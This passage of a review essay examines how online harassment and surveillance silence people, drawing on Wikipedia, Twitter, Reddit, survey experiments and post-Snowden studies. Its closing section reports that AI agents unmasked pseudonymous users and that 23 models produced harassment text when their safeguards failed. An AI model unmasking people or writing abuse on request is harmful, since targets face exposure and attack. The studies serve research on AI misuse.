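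Selection fits these results, but neither study tests it, because neither includes people who decided against running. Preparation could also explain why women stay. Jarman notes that groups that train women candidates advise them to strengthen their digital security, hand their accounts to staff and build networks with other women. If that is what protects them, it could protect other people too, which selection could not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to find people who are thinking about running and follow them until they decide.

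Wikipedia's records come closer to showing when people join, because they start with a user's first edit, which anyone can make. Newcomers have a high risk of leaving, while editors who have made 100 edits have a low one, as we would expect if the people most prone to leave did so early. But many newcomers were only trying the site out, so the pattern also reflects how little they had put into it.

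### When targets answer back

Many people respond to abuse by saying more. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2022) examined a random sample of 79,799 English-language Twitter conversations from August and September 2021. In 10,953 of them, the person who started the conversation received a toxic reply. Of these targets, 60.3% posted at least one reply in the conversation, compared with 47.4% of the people who started the other conversations. About 15% of targets wrote something toxic themselves, compared with 4% of the others, and 12% of targets unfollowed an attacker. Another 31% did not react in any way the researchers measured.

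Hardly any of the targets left. Only 51 deactivated their accounts, and about 0.6% made them private, so only their followers could see their tweets. Targets were not significantly more likely than other authors to do either. They were also no more likely to delete the tweet that had attracted the abuse.

The higher reply rate partly reflects the size of the conversations. Those with toxic replies averaged 16 tweets and the others five, so the targets had more to answer. After allowing for this, Aleksandric and colleagues found that targets replied less when a larger share of the direct replies to their original tweet was toxic, and more when the toxicity came further down, in replies to replies. In the second case, the targets' replies may have led to the toxicity, because an argument gets that far down only if somebody keeps replying, often the target.

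These results are compatible with the Wikipedia results. Someone who argues with a stranger on Monday may still post less over the following month, and the Twitter study did not measure how much targets tweeted later. The typical target also had only one attacker. The study is still evidence against the idea that a single rude reply usually silences people immediately.

Toxic tweets seem to draw few toxic replies. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that the first reply to a toxic tweet was itself toxic in only a small number of conversations. Targets who stay to argue may also lose support over time. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of abuse against journalists, found that supporters appeared only in the early stages of conversations, while attackers and bystanders became more toxic as the exchange went on. The researchers conclude that the abuse discourages supporters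 from taking part, but supporters may simply tend to say something kind once and then leave the conversation.

### Attacks on newcomers to Reddit

Reddit is divided into forums on particular subjects, called subreddits. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *No Love Among Haters*, studied whether newcomers kept posting after their first post in 25 hateful subreddits and 25 ordinary ones of similar size. They matched newcomers who received a reply with similar newcomers who did not. For each subreddit, they then divided the share who kept posting after a reply by the share who kept posting without one. Among newcomers whose first post was a comment in somebody else's thread, this ratio averaged 1.03 in ordinary subreddits and 0.98 in hateful ones. So replies slightly encouraged newcomers in the ordinary subreddits and slightly discouraged them in the hateful ones, where replies were more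 often attacks.

The content of a reply mattered more than whether the commenter received one. In both kinds of subreddit, commenters were less likely to post again after a reply that attacked them. General toxicity had no significant link with leaving in the ordinary subreddits. Hickey and colleagues suggest this may be because the software also counts swearing that insults nobody. These findings support the view that abuse aimed at a person silences her more than a generally unpleasant atmosphere does.

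However, the effect of one attack was small. The study's published coefficients imply that in a typical ordinary subreddit, about 53% of newcomers posted again if their first comment got no reply, compared with 56% after a neutral reply and 52% after a clear attack. An attack there was about as discouraging as being ignored. In hateful subreddits, the figures were 52% after no reply, 54% after a neutral reply and 46% after a clear attack.

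The reduction among Wikipedia newcomers, from 53% to about 29% in the earlier calculation, is much larger. Some of the difference could be real, since a new Wikipedia editor has done unpaid work and may care more about how people receive it. But many insulted Wikipedia newcomers had probably also had their edits rejected, so the Wikipedia figure likely overstates the effect of the insult alone. The Reddit figure doesn't necessarily measure a loss of speech, because a newcomer who leaves one subreddit may go straight to another.

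Hickey and colleagues also simulated what would happen if nobody wrote attacking, toxic or negative replies to newcomers. In the simulation, the hateful subreddits gained many more active users, while the ordinary ones changed little. Ordinary communities lose few newcomers to attacks partly because attacks there are rare, so they could lose more if software made attacks common.

Hiding abuse from a whole community may make little difference to how its members behave, at least at today's levels of abuse. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, in which filtering offensive posts and comments did not change what users did. Most of those users were presumably onlookers rather than targets.

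### After the first hundred days

Most of these studies end early. Belschner's 15% figure applies to a few days. Aleksandric and colleagues tracked accounts for nine weeks but analysed deactivations on the third day, when most occurred. On Wikipedia, recipients of toxic comments were less active on each of the 100 days after the comment than on the corresponding day before it, so the effect had not worn off when measurement ended.

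Two analyses cover longer periods. The Wikipedia leaving rates count an editor as having left if she made no more edits before the data ended. For many editors that was years later, so leaving usually means a very long absence, although some who were insulted near the end of the period may only have been taking a break. Jarman follows legislators through several elections and kept tracking those who left, in case they ran again. Most state legislators serve two-year terms, so someone who gives up a seat is usually out of it for at least two years.

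None of these studies tracks month by month how a target's speech recovers after the first 100 days. They also don't separate people who faced a long campaign from people who received a few insults, and the first group could take much longer to return.

The total loss over a year depends heavily on the missing months. If every English Wikipedia editor recovered on day 101, the average loss would be 1.2 active days. If the loss continued at the same rate all year, it would be 4.4 days. The true figure is probably between the two, because some of the editors who left after an insult would have stopped editing later in the year anyway.

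## What experiments show about hostile comments and onlookers

Experiments can separate the effect of an insult from the effect of the dispute that produced it, which activity records can't do. Researchers decide at random who sees the hostility, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. But experiments are less realistic, because in most of those on hostile comments, participants spend a few minutes reading abuse of somebody else and then report what they would do.

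### Sexist comments under a news story

For *Do Sexist Comments Hinder Participation in Online Political Discussions?*, the communication researchers Sabine Reich and Marko Bachl surveyed 750 Germans in June 2020, using a sample that matched the population in gender, age and education. Everyone saw a screenshot of a news story about parental leave that quoted a woman scientist, with several neutral comments underneath. One group also saw a comment that questioned the scientist's ability because she was a woman, and two replies that joined in. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how likely they were to comment, how much they would fear being attacked if they did, and how competent they felt to contribute.

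The sexist comments made people more afraid of punishment but no less willing to comment. Women's fear rose by 0.38 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and men's rose by a similar amount. Women who saw the sexist comments were 0.11 points more willing to comment than women who did not, a difference well within chance. Reich and Bachl had predicted that the comments would make women less willing to comment and feel less competent, but they found neither effect.

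The study could still have missed a small fall in women's willingness to comment. The published statistics give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The researchers estimated a 76% chance of detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations), but that figure applies to a comparison using the whole sample. For the women alone, the chance was about 60%.

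Most participants also had little interest in commenting. Their average willingness to comment was 2.2 on a scale that starts at 1. Under the deterrence account, the sexist comments raised the expected punishment, but most of these people saw so little value in commenting that they would have stayed silent anyway. Reich and Bachl suggest repeating the test with people who take part more, such as regular social media users.

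The researchers also wonder whether women have grown used to sexism online. If so, the comparison group had years of exposure too, and the experiment measured only the effect of three more comments.

### One hostile comment against three

Reich and Bachl's second experiment varied the number of attacks. Bachl describes it in FU Berlin's *Article on effect of sexism on women’s participation in political online discussions* (2025). More than 500 German women each viewed a series of realistic political posts from Tagesschau, a major German news outlet. Some posts quoted a female politician and others a male one. The comments underneath were civil or included one or three sexist attacks on the female politician. After each post, the women rated how likely they were to like or comment on it, how qualified they felt to join in, and how much they feared harassment.

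One sexist comment made the women more afraid and less likely to like the post. Three comments increased their fear further and also made them feel less confident and less qualified. Seeing a female politician quoted made no difference to women's willingness to take part, although Reich and Bachl had expected it to encourage them.

The researchers explain the results through social norms, saying that people learn from comments what a community punishes. A woman who sees another woman attacked may fear the same treatment and also start to doubt that she has anything useful to say. Either reaction could keep her quiet, because fear makes speaking seem riskier and doubt makes it seem less worthwhile.

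Other experiments support part of this explanation. *Gendered Perceptions and the Costs of Political Toxicity* found that people more often interpret hostile behaviour towards women as prejudice and as an attempt to remove women from politics. A woman who sees an attack as aimed at women in general has more reason to fear for herself than one who sees it as a quarrel with a particular politician. But these experiments measured how people interpret hostility and did not test whether it makes them go quiet.

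The second experiment provides weaker evidence about speech itself than some descriptions suggest. ZeMKI's *New Research Paper by Sabine Reich and Marko Bachl* (2025), a summary from the media research centre at the University of Bremen, describes a significant fall in women's intention to participate. The paper's abstract reports only "some support" for harmful effects, and Bachl's account mentions a fall in liking but none in commenting. The abstract's wording is the safer guide. Liking a post takes one click and expresses very little, so women lose much less when they stop liking posts than when they stop writing.

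Both experiments included a condition with three hostile messages, and both found more fear, but only the second found lower confidence. One possible reason is that the second experiment asked each woman about several posts, which makes small effects easier to detect. Its posts were also about politicians instead of a scientist. A woman who sees some posts with sexist comments and some without may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

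Three comments had more effect than one. In the 2020 experiment, three hostile messages raised women's fear by 0.38 points, and the average fear score was about 2.8. If every further message added as much, the average would reach the top of the scale at about the 33rd message. The effect on the ratings must therefore level off somewhere, but a comparison of one comment with three can't show where. This matters for automation because software can send many more messages with little extra effort. If fear levels off after ten messages, the next thousand would add little to onlookers' fear, though they could still exhaust the target.

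### Running for office and risking deletion

In *Part of the job?*, Vrielink and van der Pas (2024) showed UK citizens abusive or sexist Twitter comments directed at politicians and measured the participants' interest in running for office. Seeing abuse generally did not easily deter people, but they found evidence that sexist comments discouraged women. They had expected the comments to reduce interest, particularly among people of the same gender as the politician, but many of their predictions failed.

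The result for women deserves some weight because Vrielink and van der Pas predicted it before collecting the data. But when researchers test many predictions and most fail, one may succeed by chance, so the finding needs repeating.

*Part of the Job?* also reports that the participants already had very negative expectations of what candidates experience online. Someone who expects abuse learns little from seeing another example. This fits Jarman's suggestion that people unwilling to put up with abuse rule out politics early. If they do, an experiment that shows people a few more hostile comments comes too late to measure most of the loss of potential candidates.

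Zhaodi Chen and Junghun Han studied milder forms of rejection in an experiment summarised by The Society Pages, a sociology website. Participants imagined anonymously posting their opinions about COVID-19 social distancing on a public forum. In some scenarios other users might dislike the post, and in others the post might be deleted. The risk of deletion made women significantly less willing to post, but the risk of dislikes did not. Neither risk significantly affected men's willingness, though that alone doesn't show that men and women respond differently.

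People can still read a disliked post, but writing a post is pointless if it gets deleted. The women may therefore have been responding to the lower value of speaking rather than to fear of punishment. Because the imagined posts were anonymous, the experiment provides little evidence about personal attacks. It does suggest that a platform could discourage the people it is trying to protect if its filters also delete their posts by mistake.

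### Who receives the hostility

Experiments can also show whom people choose to attack. In *The Silenced Text*, Yan and Bernhard (2023) worked with NextGen America, a progressive political organisation. In 2018 its volunteers texted 60,356 supporters asking them to attend a rally against gun violence, and 75,231 asking them to call their representative about the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers randomised whether each text carried the name Jessica, Michael, Taylor or no name, and kept the messages otherwise identical.

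Texts sent under the name Jessica received 2.74 more offensive replies per 1,000 than texts sent under the name Michael. Yan and Bernhard describe this as a 202% increase, which implies rates of about 4.1 and 1.4 per 1,000. The average volunteer sent about 1,300 texts, so someone using a woman's name throughout would receive about five offensive replies, and someone using a man's name about two. All the supporters on the list had agreed to hear from the organisation, so strangers would probably be ruder.

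Because the names were assigned at random, the volunteers' own behaviour can't explain why Jessica got more offensive replies than Michael. Hostility to women can't explain the whole pattern either, since texts with no name got almost as many offensive replies as Jessica's. People may have taken the unnamed texts for spam.

These experiments measured who receives hostility, but not who withdraws because of it. Yan and Bernhard use "withdrawal" to mean recipients politely asking for no more texts, and they did not measure whether any volunteers gave up. Jessica was also no less effective, since supporters were more likely to reply to her and to agree to call their representative. A campaign manager looking only at results would therefore have reason to prefer the name Jessica, even though it attracted the most abuse.

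### Putting a name to an opinion

Morales and Samahita's *Conformity and Silence* (2025) came closer to measuring whether people actually speak out, which is harder than saying they would. In 2021 and 2023, they asked 3,152 Americans for their views on trans women in women's sport and on whether people are too sensitive about race. They then asked each participant for permission to publish their answer, with their name, on a public Twitter page.

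Morales and Samahita also used tickets for a $100 lottery to measure how strongly participants held to their decisions. Participants who agreed to publish could give up some of their ten tickets to keep their answer private, and those who refused could earn up to 50 extra tickets by changing their minds. The researchers expected the recruitment company to refuse to hand over participants' names, but explained this only at the end. Only 13% of the participants who were asked thought publication extremely unlikely, so most had some reason to take the choice seriously.

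Participants agreed to publish under their own name 24% of the time. Some had first read a warning about "cancel culture", with examples of people who lost their jobs over something they had posted. Agreement was about two percentage points lower among those who read the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points, which would mean the warning had silenced a fifth of those otherwise willing to speak, to a rise of about one.

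Learning what other people had done had a larger effect. Some participants read that 60% or more of an earlier group had agreed to publish, while others read that 13% or fewer had. Agreement was about five percentage points higher in the first group. The effect appeared only among participants who had not read the warning about backlash. This result supports the spiral of silence, but the effect is small. The two messages differed by about 53 points, so each ten-point fall in the share who seemed willing to speak reduced actual willingness by about one point. At that rate, if harassment silenced ten people in every hundred, about one more would stay silent as a result. This assumes that people notice the silence and respond in proportion to it.

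People may change what they say instead of going quiet. In the 2021 experiment, participants who knew their answers might be published gave answers that were about 0.3 points more liberal on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for their background. Participants were also most willing to publish liberal answers. The shift matches Penney's account of chilling as conformity.

Measuring actual posts over a longer period gives more mixed results. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Of these, 331 posted at least once. Participants who saw the discussion as toxic were more likely to post nothing, but among people who did post, those who saw it as toxic posted more.

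The researchers did not randomise toxicity, so this is a correlation. People who post often may get into more arguments and so see more toxicity. Still, if hostility silences some people and provokes others, an experiment that reports only the average could find no effect even though many people had changed their behaviour. Quieter people would also comment less, and combative people would comment more. The researchers did randomise payment and reminders to be civil. Paying people $2 for each day they commented made participation more equal, while the reminders had no detectable effect on it.

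General unpleasantness doesn't seem to drive many onlookers away. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts from some of 742 users for six weeks. Those users became slightly less engaged, while the trials in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* found no change. Neither study tested the effect of a campaign against someone the onlookers knew or identified with.

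### Why nobody can test a real campaign

Ethical limits keep these experiments mild. Reich and Bachl left out name-calling, threats and sexual remarks, and participants rated the sexist comments only around the middle of the hostility scale. Morales and Samahita described backlash to their participants but would not expose them to it.

An experiment that staged a realistic harassment campaign would be much harder to justify, because participants must know what they are agreeing to and be free to stop. Targets of real campaigns are afraid partly because they don't know who the attackers are, what they will do next or when they will stop. If researchers explained all this in advance, they would remove much of the fear they wanted to study. If they hid it, they would be terrorising someone without her consent. Explaining the deception afterwards would not undo weeks of fear, and a home address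 can't reliably be made private again once it has been published.

The experiments leave the effect of more harassment almost entirely unknown. Suppose one woman receives 400 messages in a day, and another receives the same total at ten a day for 40 days. The first might recover within a week while the second gives up her column, or the reverse. The effect could also depend on how many people seem to be writing, or on whether the messages mention her children's school. Automation could change all of these at once, and none of these experiments varied them for a person under attack.

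Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning protection from harassment rather than harassment itself. Suppose 1,000 people already under attack ask for help from a service that can screen messages for only 500 of them. A lottery would be a fair way to choose, and researchers could compare how much each group posted over the following months. If the screened group saw ten hostile messages a week and the others saw 200, the difference in posting would show how much seeing the extra 190 reduced their speech. It would not measure the effect of the fear that comes from knowing the attackers are still there, because the people with screening would know that too.

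## What studies of surveillance show

A harassed person has to cope with fear, extra work and public accusations at once. Studying surveillance lets researchers look at the fear largely by itself, because a watcher sends no messages. Researchers also know the date on which millions of people learned that somebody powerful might be watching them. On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic spying agency. The documents described the NSA's access to data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft.

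### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people read less about terrorism after the leaks. The US Department of Homeland Security keeps a list of words that its staff look for on social media. Penney took the words listed under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles on English Wikipedia. Readers opened these articles about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most topics were only mildly sensitive.

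Monthly views of the 48 articles averaged 2.78 million before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. But two averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline that was already under way. An interrupted time series can, by fitting one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. Penney's model was:

Views = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *s*

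Here *t* is the number of the month, *D* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and *s* is the number of months since the leaks. The model estimates the starting level (*a*), the monthly growth before the leaks (*b*), the sudden change in June 2013 (*c*) and the change in monthly growth after that (*d*). If the leaks made no difference, *c* and *d* should be close to zero.

For all 48 articles, views immediately dropped by 995,085 (*c* was −995,085), about a third of the views in May 2013, and the trend did not change significantly. However, fighting between Israel and Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014 had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or 24%, and views went from growing by 41,421 a month to shrinking by 26,092 a month (*d* was −67,513). Penney concluded that the chilling effect might be long-term or even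 permanent.

| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate drop in June 2013 | Change in trend |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | Not significant |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Growth became decline |
| 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Growth became decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19%, not significant | Not significant |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2%, not significant | Not significant |
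| All articles | 15% | Not significant |

### What else could explain the drop

Part of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month. Penney subtracts that 15%, which leaves a drop of about 10%. The difference between the most sensitive articles and those on domestic security is 7 percentage points (26% against 19%), or 18 points (25% against 7%) when the model corrects for each month's views tending to resemble the previous month's. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the comparison.

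In 2018 the study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation brought against the NSA in 2015. The Justice Department hired a statistician to criticise it. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks became public. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have sent readers to articles on car bombs and ammonium nitrate. If so, it tilted the pre-leak trend upwards, and some of the return to normal was then measured as fear of surveillance. Wikipedia's readership also tends to dip in summer, when students are on holiday, and the model did not adjust for this.

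Penney replied that a break in June fitted the data better than a break in a neighbouring month. Salzberg answered that no single break could describe the page views, because they had gone up and down several times for different reasons. But he offered no model of his own. His criticism makes the estimate less reliable but doesn't show that the true effect was zero.

Factors other than surveillance could explain the trend more easily than the sudden drop. As The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* noted, Penney counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to their phones. According to Salzberg, the mobile share of English Wikipedia's views rose from about 12% to 32% during the study. If the terrorism articles followed the same pattern at a steady pace, the move to phones alone would have removed roughly 18,000 desktop views a month in the later period,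 about two-thirds of the monthly decline. It would not explain why views had been growing before June, or why they dropped so quickly.

It is also implausible that the earlier growth would otherwise have continued, because the loss would then have widened from 24% of expected views in June 2013 to nearly half by August 2014. Readers would have had to become much more afraid as the news got older. Salzberg's longer series, which makes a rough adjustment for mobile views, shows views in 2015 and 2016 at or above their earlier levels. Terrorist attacks in those years also drew readers, so this doesn't prove that the fear had gone, but it leaves little support for a permanent effect. The evidence fits a temporary drop of about 10%, with a wide margin of error.

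### Sensitive searches on Google

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already looked for a similar effect in Google searches. For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), they tracked 282 search terms during 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, others from people asked to think of embarrassing searches, and others from Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get a user into trouble.

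In the United States, searches fell mostly for terms that might cause trouble with the government. In the other countries, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell as well. A user in Germany had little reason to think the NSA would tell his friends about an embarrassing illness, so this decline suggests a more general unease about being watched.

The size of the drop varies between versions of the work. The 2015 paper gives a fall of roughly 10% for terms likely to cause trouble with the government. Penney and The Signpost quote a fall of 5% for sensitive terms. *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), Penney's evidence for Wikimedia in the court case, puts the figure in the version published in 2017 at 4%. Salzberg says the effect in that version shrank and lost statistical significance when Marthews and Tucker controlled for more variables.

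Even the largest Google figure is well below the immediate drop of 24% to 34% that Penney found on Wikipedia. Much of the gap comes from how Google and Wikipedia report their data. The search figures come from Google Trends, which measures a term's popularity relative to all searches, so a general fall in Google's traffic would not affect them. Penney's raw counts include a general fall of 15% in Wikipedia's traffic. After he subtracts that fall, his figure is 10%, which is about twice the 5% usually quoted for Google and matches the figure in the 2015 paper.

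The remaining difference could have several causes. Penney studied only terrorism topics, while the Google list included words as harmless as "agriculture". Searching for a term also differs from opening an article, since people may search and then read nothing, or reach an article through a link on another Wikipedia page.

Neither study shows how much reading people gave up. Someone who stopped using Google for sensitive searches may have moved to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy. DuckDuckGo had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are a small part of the total, so even a few people switching could affect the result. Penney could not tell whether his missing readers had found the same information elsewhere.

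Surveys from the period found larger shares of people holding back. Penney cites PEN America's October 2013 survey of 520 American writers, in which 16% said they had avoided searching for, or visiting websites on, controversial or suspicious topics, and another 12% said they had seriously considered it. These writers may have been more worried than the average Google user, and many may have avoided only a few searches, so the 16% is compatible with a much smaller fall in searches.

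### An experiment on feeling watched

Random assignment keeps events such as wars, bombings and school holidays from skewing the comparison. Festic and colleagues recruited a representative sample of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2023 and contacted them 19 times over six weeks. They analyzed the 827 people who completed at least 12 of the prompts. Each prompt was a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned the collection of people's data rather than one that did not. For example, one article reported on new abortion bans in US states, while the version that mentioned data collection described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared somebody could use the data against them.

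Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel giving their opinion on the subject online. They also searched for information about it and pasted in a link, or said that they did not feel comfortable doing so. For some subjects, they answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, or declined because they felt uncomfortable. Festic and colleagues compared each person's answers after the two kinds of prompt, leaving out two subjects on which the data-collection version had not made people feel more watched.

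Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points after a prompt about data collection. The odds of feeling comfortable also fell, with an odds ratio of 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing personal information. If 80 people in 100 would normally feel comfortable doing each, about 78 would feel comfortable searching after the prompt and about 75 would feel comfortable disclosing personal information.

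These effects are small but statistically clear. They also varied between people, with the effect on opinion-sharing plausibly ranging from a fall of 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in six became slightly more willing to speak. Festic and colleagues suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by exercising that freedom, as some harassed writers say they do.

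Women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men with sharing opinions to begin with, a gap twice the effect of a prompt. But the researchers found no sign that women, older people or less educated people reacted more strongly to the prompts. The evidence for this is strongest for sharing opinions, because the models meant to compare individual reactions between groups produced no usable estimates for searching and disclosure.

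The researchers think the prompts worked by making people feel watched. However, participants' sense of being watched rose by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a quarter of the fall in their comfort with sharing opinions. Most of them may already have felt watched, and the prompt may only have reminded them of it. Another possible reason is that the two articles covered somewhat different subjects. A person may hesitate to discuss period-tracking apps for reasons unrelated to her own data.

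Participants who happened to get more prompts about data collection were not reliably less comfortable overall. They were less comfortable searching (*p* = 0.031), but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. This is weak evidence that the effects don't build up, because most participants got a similar number of prompts, typically about 13. A proper test would have needed one group that got two prompts and another that got 17.

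In discussion groups with 33 of the participants, some said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of surveillance by a government or a company. It measures how one more reminder of surveillance affects people who already live with it.

### General surveillance and personal threats

Being watched along with everybody else is less frightening than being singled out. The survey mentioned earlier, from Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), asked 1,212 US internet users in 2014 how they would respond to several imagined situations. After a legal threat sent to them personally over something they had posted, 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. The figure was 62% if they learned that the government was monitoring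 people online, and 39% under a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying.

The pattern differed for searching. Government monitoring would make 78% more careful about what they searched for, compared with 59% for the personal threat. (The paper also gives 77% for the personal threat in one place, but that figure appears to be for a different scenario.) The difference makes sense because the threat concerned something a person had published, rather than a search, and people seem to become careful mainly about the activity they think brought the danger.

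Women were more likely than men to say that a personal threat would make them speak less, but Penney found no such difference for government surveillance. The Swiss experiment also found no gender difference in reactions to surveillance. Women may therefore react more strongly to threats aimed at them than to surveillance of everyone. This would fit the Finnish finding that harassed women censor themselves more than harassed men.

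Penney also asked what people would do if they believed the personal threat was mistaken. Only 34% said they would challenge it, and the most common reasons for not doing so were cost and time. Seventy per cent said they would be unlikely to post the material again, while 15% said the threat would make them likely to repost it. The respondents were predicting their behaviour while in no danger, so they may have overestimated their caution or their courage.

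When a real threat appeared in Hong Kong, fear did not reduce expression. Festic and colleagues summarise a study by Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024), who surveyed 504 people before and after the national security law took effect. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and people who feared it more took greater care over their privacy. Those who took greater care were also more politically engaged on Facebook, perhaps because they could control who saw their posts. But the second survey would miss anyone who refused to answer it, and the most frightened people had the most reason to refuse. Festic and colleagues also summarise a study by Oz and Yanik, who surveyed 484 Turkish users of X and found that fear of surveillance was associated with staying silent.

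In 2025 the US government widened its checks on visa applicants' social media, which combine surveillance with a penalty for a particular person. An interrupted time series could test whether non-citizens in the United States now post less, using citizens as the comparison group. The study would have to separate people who stopped posting from those who only made their accounts private, because the Hong Kong results suggest that people with private accounts may still be speaking.

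### Being watched and being attacked

Uncertainty affects people under surveillance and people facing harassment in much the same way. Penney notes that there is no evidence that governments punished people for reading Wikipedia, so a definite fear of prosecution can't explain why some readers stayed away. They didn't know who was watching or what might happen to them. A woman who gets a threat from an anonymous account also doesn't know whether the sender is a bored teenager or someone on her street. Harassment adds a personal threat, which silenced more people in Penney's survey than surveillance did.

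Penney's survey also supports the idea that onlookers go quiet. Of its respondents, 76% said they would be more careful about what they said online if a friend posted about receiving a legal threat, almost as many as the 81% who said so about receiving one themselves. The Swiss participants were mostly reading about things that had happened to others, so the small effects in that experiment are better evidence about distant onlookers than about targets.

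But people under surveillance, unlike targets of harassment, have no messages to read, no accounts to block and no employer asking about accusations. Surveillance studies therefore leave out exhaustion and damage to reputation, two of the main ways harassment silences people. They also can't show what happens when the number of messages rises from ten to a thousand, because the NSA could watch a thousand times as many people without any of them noticing a difference.

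A target of harassment can see when the attacks slow down, report the worst accounts and ask friends to defend her, but someone who suspects that a government is reading his messages never gets a sign that it has stopped. Fear of surveillance could therefore last longer than fear of harassment even if it is weaker, though the Wikipedia figures for 2015 and 2016 show little sign that it did.

Readers under surveillance can often protect themselves without giving anything up, by changing search engines or hiding their names. Columnists and councillors need people to know who they are, so if they hid they would lose the audience they are trying to reach. Anonymous speakers are better protected from harassment, but only until someone identifies them, and language models may make that easier. An anonymous blogger who learned that software could identify her might feel watched before anyone had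 attacked her.

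## What tests show language models can add

Running a harassment campaign involves finding out about the target, writing the messages, replying to her for days or weeks, and making many accounts sound like different people. Researchers have tested language models on each of these tasks, but mostly to study privacy, fraud and political persuasion. The tests therefore show what models can do more clearly than how a target of harassment would react.

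### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

People who write about a violent partner, an employer or a government often do so only because they expect to stay anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify anonymous writers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had made their identities public by linking their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the user.

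The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52%. It used clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but each profile took minutes and cost a few dollars, while a person might need hours.

These users were easier to identify than most, because people who publish their names have little reason to hide other details. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues did not try to unmask anyone on either site who was truly anonymous. They came closest to doing so with partly redacted interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. From 33 interviews that mentioned past research, the agent correctly identified nine scientists and misidentified two, as far as the researchers could judge.

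On harder profiles, the agent would probably answer less often and get a larger share of its answers wrong. The researchers argue that it should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts than about the ones in the test. But if it still named the wrong person for 7% of accounts and the right one for only 20%, more than a quarter of its answers would be wrong, and the strangers it named might receive abuse meant for somebody else.

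The search also works in the other direction, starting with a known person and looking for where she writes, as a stalker would. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the matching ones. They found more than half of them, and 90% of the matches they made were correct. An older method without language models found 0.1%.

Some harassment victims start again under a different name, but this may protect them less than they expect. To simulate this, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, a year apart, and tried to match the two sets among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the users while keeping 99% of the matches correct. Each user's two sets came from the same account, so these users were not trying to hide. A target who dropped her old subjects and habits would be harder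 to match, but giving up those subjects is also a form of withdrawal.

People who say more under a pseudonym are also easier to identify. In a test on Reddit's film forums, the researchers matched 3% of users whose two sets of posts had only one film in common, and 48% of those with ten or more in common.

### Willingness to write abuse

Developers train commercial models to refuse requests for abuse. For *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 pieces of harmful text from 23 models made by companies including OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, but not Anthropic. They sorted the text into 15 categories, one of which was harassment and defamation. Every model produced harmful text in all 15.

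The researchers collected this text under conditions where they expected safeguards to fail. The result shows that all 23 models can write abuse and that their safeguards have gaps, but not how often the models would refuse a plain request. Safeguards can also fail over long exchanges, as Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, using two older models and simulated victims.

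Ma and colleagues also scored how harmful each model's output was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall scores ranged from 0.40 to about 0.70. Half of the score came from another AI model, which compared pairs of texts and picked the one that gave more usable dangerous information. This works for comparing instructions for making a weapon, but an insult contains no instructions, so the scores are a weak measure of which model's abuse would hurt a person most.

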